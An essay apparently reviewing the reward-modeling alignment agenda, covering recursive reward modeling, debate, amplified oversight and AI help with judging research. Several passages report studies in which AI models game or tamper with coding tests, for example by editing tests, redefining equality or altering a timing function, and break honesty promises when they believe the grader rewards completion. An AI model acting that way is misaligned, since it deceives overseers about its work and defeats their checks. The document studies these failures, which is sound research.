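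Developers have also returned to rewards that a program can compute, especially for mathematics and code, where an answer can match a known result or pass a set of tests. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task and told models to follow the task, so any model that passed must have cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of a set of tasks involving large software projects and on 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained problems. On a harsher version of the short problems, its cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% when it was told to stop and report flawed tests.

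Some of this cheating was gaming, as when a model wrote code that recognized the test input and returned the expected wrong answer. Much of it was closer to tampering, with models editing the tests or redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Zhong and colleagues also cite a report by the evaluator METR that OpenAI's o3 had altered a timing function to distort its score. Tampering no longer looks contrived, though the 2018 advice about it was sound. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but didn't prevent the other tricks. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing but somewhat reduced honest performance.

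RL seems to make the problem worse. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after RL training for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited its instructions more often, by 32% to 170%. All four trained models had learned from rewards that a program could check, and some had also learned from reward models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much learned rewards contributed. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% elsewhere, which suggests that flawed tests contributed.

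More capable models do not always hack their rewards more. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates range from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained heavily with RL. But a low rate may not carry over to other tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

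### Agents that pursue the reward itself

Leike and colleagues also favoured keeping the goal separate from the behaviour because anyone who understood the reward function would know what the agent was optimizing for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An agent can earn high reward by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader (whatever scores its output) will reward and doing that, a tendency they call *reward-seeking*. The two kinds of agent act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

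To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The researchers used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test.

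They applied this to versions of o3 saved during an RL run that had no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. An agent loyal to its developers would have shown the opposite pattern, because in each case the leadership wanted the behavior that the grader did not reward. In a related set of coding tests, the model's sensitivity to authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some tasks than in others, and these were not the models that OpenAI released.

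None of the five challenges quite covers this. The reward-result gap comes closest, but it concerns agents that fail to maximize their reward, and a reward-seeker may maximize its reward very well. A more accurate reward model would not distinguish the two agents either, since both would get top scores. They would behave differently only when the grader was absent or easy to fool, which is when the developers would most need the agent to share their goal.

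### Whose preferences, and how reliable?

Leike and colleagues limited their paper to one agent and one user. They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences and when the agent should disobey. They claimed their method was neutral on such questions, provided it received enough feedback.

This neutrality is hard to keep when developers train a language model for millions of users. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The preference formula fits this with a reward difference of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4, the same as for one person who chose A 60% of the time. An agent that maximizes the reward will always give answer A, which amounts to majority rule, even if the developers never decided to adopt it.

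Reward modeling raises difficulties even with a single user. In the LessWrong comments on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the writer Wei Dai objected that a user's judgment is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations. A very capable AI might change the user's surroundings so much that this judgment stopped working. Leike replied that this was "an obviously important problem" and that DeepMind was thinking about it, but that it was outside the paper's scope. He and his co-authors had focused on one agent and one user because they thought this case was the hardest technical part of alignment.

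Wei Dai did not accept the division. He imagined a user who was also an AI, with preferences that made sense in familiar situations and were random elsewhere. An agent could steer this user into unfamiliar situations and then satisfy the random preferences it found there. A simple definition would count that agent as aligned, but most people would find its behavior unacceptable. Dai allowed that solving the easier case of a reliable user might be good practice for the full problem, as long as researchers were clear about what remained. His objection also bears on Assumption 1. If people have no settled intentions about a situation they have never imagined, a reward model has nothing to learn accurately there, however much feedback they give.

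## Recursive reward modeling: using trained agents to help people judge harder tasks

Reward modeling depends on someone being able to tell which of two outcomes is better. Most people can judge backflips, but few can judge machine code or the design of a corporate network, and nobody can quickly judge the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. UK AISI describes this as the problem of scalable oversight, meaning how to reward AI systems correctly when people cannot efficiently judge what the systems do. Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which people train agents to help them judge outcomes.

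### Assumption 2

Recursive reward modeling depends on the paper's second assumption, that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Evaluation can be easier because it takes less labour or fewer insights. For example, a diner who cannot cook can still tell that a soup is bad. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves, and an agent that only helps with evaluation has an easier task than the agent being evaluated.

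Leike and colleagues admitted an exception to this assumption for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. For example, anyone can answer "no" when asked whether 8,633 is a prime number, but judging that answer takes as much work as working it out. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since "No, because it is 89 × 97" takes one multiplication to check. Asking for an explanation works well for arithmetic, but it is less reliable where a wrong explanation can be as convincing as a right one.

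### Training from the bottom up

People first use ordinary reward modeling to train an agent, A₁, on a task they can judge unaided. They then train A₂ on a harder task, with A₁ helping them judge the results. A₁ might summarize A₂'s work, look up relevant facts, or solve a small problem they have split off. A₂ can then help people judge A₃, and so on. At every stage, people give the feedback and a reward model learns from it.

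In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 interview, Leike explained how he would plan this for an agent that designs computer chips. Even an expert could not take in the whole design, but the expert knows what matters, such as how many calculations the chip does per second and how hot it gets. A helper agent takes on each of these, for example by writing a report on heat. If people cannot judge that report, they split the job again, until they reach jobs they can judge by looking. Training starts with those jobs and works back up. Consulting every helper and every person about each thing the chip-designing agent does would be far too slow, so one model learns to predict their combined verdict and supplies the reward.

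Leike said then that the recursive part was "only in the idea stage". Few tasks would make a good test, because the task had to be too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for the agents of 2019. He suggested chess, with an amateur judging whether a position was checkmate while a helper coloured the squares under threat. But he doubted that this would teach researchers much that simpler experiments could not.

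### The fantasy novelist

Leike and colleagues' main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. People would need help judging its drafts because reading them takes so long. If a draft has 120,000 words and a person reads 250 words a minute (invented but realistic numbers), reading one draft takes eight hours and comparing two takes sixteen. Christiano and colleagues used about 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game. That many comparisons between novels would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 working years.

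In the paper's version, one helper summarizes the plot. Others check spelling and grammar, summarize how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Each job covers one aspect of the book and involves much less writing than a novel, and most educated people could do it. People also train the helpers with reward modeling. To train the plot summarizer, for instance, they could read a chapter and mark the better of two summaries.

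When the novelist produces two drafts, the helpers report on both. A person reads the reports and chooses a draft, and the novelist's reward model learns from the choice. If the reports on each draft come to 3,000 words, a comparison takes 24 minutes, and 5,000 comparisons take 2,000 hours, about one working year. This total excludes the time people spend training the helpers, but the same helpers can report on every later draft.

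The evaluator saves time by not reading the novels, so their choice depends on what the reports contain. Suppose that magic cannot raise the dead in chapter 3 but does in chapter 30. A summarizer trained on single chapters may describe both chapters accurately without mentioning the contradiction.

### Splitting the evaluation and containing errors

The contradiction is an example of a more general difficulty. Leike and colleagues wrote that the split has to cover every aspect of the task, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. None of the novelist's helpers checks for originality, so an agent could copy the plot of a published novel, change the names, and get excellent reports. Leike and colleagues hoped that one agent could propose how to split the evaluation and another could point out what the proposal omits. In the interview, Leike expected human experts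 to write the splits at first, and he thought this would be enough for many tasks with three to five levels of helpers. He called agents that propose splits "very, very far future stuff".

The scheme also fails if errors grow from stage to stage. As an illustration, suppose that the helpers only have to say whether a piece of work is acceptable, and that each stage passes on the verdict from the stage below but reverses it by mistake 5% of the time. Two mistakes cancel out, so the chance of a correct verdict after k stages is

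½ + ½ × (1 − 2 × 0.05)ᵏ

which is 95% after one stage, 86% after three and 80% after five. After many stages it approaches 50%, no better than a coin flip.

One remedy in the paper is to use several agents at each stage. If three helpers vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and accuracy after five stages is 96% instead of 80%. But if all three make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 80%. Shared mistakes are quite likely among copies of one model, and Leike and colleagues suggested using copies in some versions of the scheme. The calculation is also optimistic in treating mistakes as random. RL pushes an agent toward whatever its reward model overrates, so the agent will encounter the mistakes more often than it would by chance.

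Leike and colleagues argued that if errors stay within bounds, a case for trusting the whole series of agents could work like a mathematical proof by induction. People can judge A₁ themselves. If A₁ is aligned, it helps them align A₂, and the same step applies to every later agent. They called the growth of errors an important open question, and a year later Leike said his team had not done much work on it.

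### Plans, weaknesses and complexity theory

Leike and colleagues supported Assumption 2 with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. One problem in this field is to find a round trip that visits each of 20 towns once, using only existing roads. There are about 60 million billion possible orders, and no known method is fast on every large map, but anyone can check a proposed trip by looking up its 20 roads. Ordinary reward modeling resembles this kind of problem. In logical notation, the task is ∃x φ(x), or "there is an x such that φ(x) holds", where x is the agent's behaviour and φ is the person's approval.

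Adding a helper corresponds to a harder kind of problem, ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or "there is an x such that for every y, φ holds". When a reader of the paper said online that this step made no sense to them, Leike explained it with two agents. One proposes a plan, x, and the other names the largest weakness it can find, y. A person decides whether y is a weakness and whether the plan passes despite it. The planner wins if the plan passes and the critic wins if it fails, so the planner needs a plan that will pass despite any objection.

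For example, the planner might propose moving an office over one weekend, and the critic might point out that the lift cannot carry the server cabinet. The person then only has to look up the lift's weight limit, rather than think of everything that could go wrong. Each further stage of helpers adds another "there is" or "for every". According to Leike and colleagues, basically every formal statement that mathematicians care about has this form, with a finite number of alternations between the two, so recursive reward modeling might cover a very wide range of tasks.

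Another participant in the discussion called the analogy loose, because training does not really find the best action at each step. The formula covers every possible y, but a trained critic offers only the worst weakness it can find. If it overlooks the lift, a bad plan passes. The analogy also holds only if the person judges each weakness correctly. The belief that checking is easier than solving, which complexity theorists state as P ≠ NP, concerns the hardest cases of well-defined problems, so we can infer little from it about novels.

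### Iterated amplification and debate

Another commenter in 2018 asked whether DeepMind was proposing anything new, since Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. The commenter was glad that more people would work on Christiano's approach but disappointed that DeepMind did not seem to have a different one.

Christiano's *iterated amplification* alternates between two steps. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and calling on the agent for each piece. Distillation trains a new, faster agent to do what the amplified one did. The next round of amplification starts from this new agent. The paper described recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling as the method of training.

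Leike replied that he was not entirely sure how the two agendas related. When he and his colleagues developed their idea, they had understood amplification to be quite different. He passed the question to Christiano, who answered that recursive reward modeling fit his framework but that, as he understood it, the DeepMind team had reached it mostly independently. Christiano expected work on each to help with the other.

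The main difference between the methods is that amplification splits up the task, while recursive reward modeling splits up the work of checking the answer. To find 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, a typical form of amplification would give 1 + 2 to one copy of an agent and 3 + 4 to another, then add the results. In recursive reward modeling, a single agent can use any method to get the answer, and the helpers only assist the person checking it. The agent can therefore find methods people would not have thought of, but people know less about how it got its answer.

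*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and others at OpenAI had proposed earlier in 2018, has two agents argue before a human judge. Leike's planner and critic resemble this setup, though he noted that recursive reward modeling keeps people more involved and is not limited to text. Christiano did not count debate as a form of amplification, but he and Irving thought the two methods would probably either both work or both fail.

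### Obfuscated arguments

A later objection, the *obfuscated arguments* problem, applies to all three methods. It is that a critic may be unable to show a person what is wrong with an argument. Suppose an agent defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the agent does not know which. A critic of equal ability may be sure that the conclusion is false but still be unable to find the bad step. If it picks a step at random, it will almost always pick a sound one, and the judge will side with the argument. The judge could reject all arguments that long, but would then also reject true conclusions that need them.

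Leike, by then leading alignment work at OpenAI, replied that he had never seen good reason to believe that amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling would scale indefinitely. He did not expect the problem to interfere any time soon with alignment research, the work he most wanted AI to do. He may be right, but this is a much weaker goal than that of the 2018 paper, which called for techniques that keep working for agents with superhuman performance in many domains and said that anything less could only be a stopgap.

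He also thought that people without help probably can't avoid accepting every bad alignment proposal. He was fairly optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at judging proposals than at producing them. Rejecting some good proposals would not matter much, since an AI system can always write more, but accepting a bad one could be serious. He was less hopeful about philosophy, where he was unsure that judging is always easier than producing. He had told the Future of Life Institute that moral philosophy might lack the hard facts needed to train helpers.

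### From critics to research judgment

OpenAI has tested a single stage of AI help. In 2022 it trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 it trained a critic for computer code, which caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone. These models are long out of date, but false criticism is still a danger when the person cannot check it.

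DeepMind kept this aim, which Shah and colleagues called *amplified oversight* in their 2025 paper on severe risks. The term means using AI to help people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge alone. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists amplified oversight among the subjects of Google DeepMind's safety teams.

Research is a natural place to test Assumption 2 because it was the other main example Leike and colleagues used. They imagined an agent that runs experiments and writes a paper, with a second agent to help review it. They noted that peer reviewers routinely assess results they could not have produced. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a harder kind of judgment, picking the better of two AI safety proposals before anyone had done the research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated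 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Almost all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

The human results are also a reason for caution. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers' preferences matched one another's 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the most confident judgments. The 77% figure comes from a further restriction to pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart. It measures how often experts agree on clear cases, and nobody knows whether they were right because nobody carried out the proposals.

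The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. The models also made some rather simple errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

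TASTE does not refute Assumption 2. Opus 4.6 could easily write proposals that experts struggled to rank, but the assumption compares judging with producing *good* work, and good proposals may be even harder to write than to rank. Baig and colleagues also tested models judging alone, whereas recursive reward modeling needs people to judge better with a model's help. A model that agrees with experts 60% of the time might still help by pointing out a flaw that they could confirm. But it would be a poor replacement for them, and in a series of helpers, some agents would have to do much of the judging alone.

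In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper and proposed cheap follow-up experiments, but they were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. Models do much better when they can run experiments to find out whether their ideas work. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems with measurable scores and let them choose one experiment after another. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers work on ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery. The automated researchers' strongest methods reduced these failures significantly.

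### Mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can do nearly all the checking. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned in passing a Lean proof that had come via Claude. Lean is a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the proof was much harder to produce than to check.

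The difficulties with recursive reward modeling mostly disappear when the task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Lean checks every step, so it catches a bad one even in a long proof, and the verdict doesn't depend on a series of fallible helpers. People still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But that statement is short, and many mathematicians can read it. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes a safety proposal good, which is why Baig and colleagues had to ask ten researchers.
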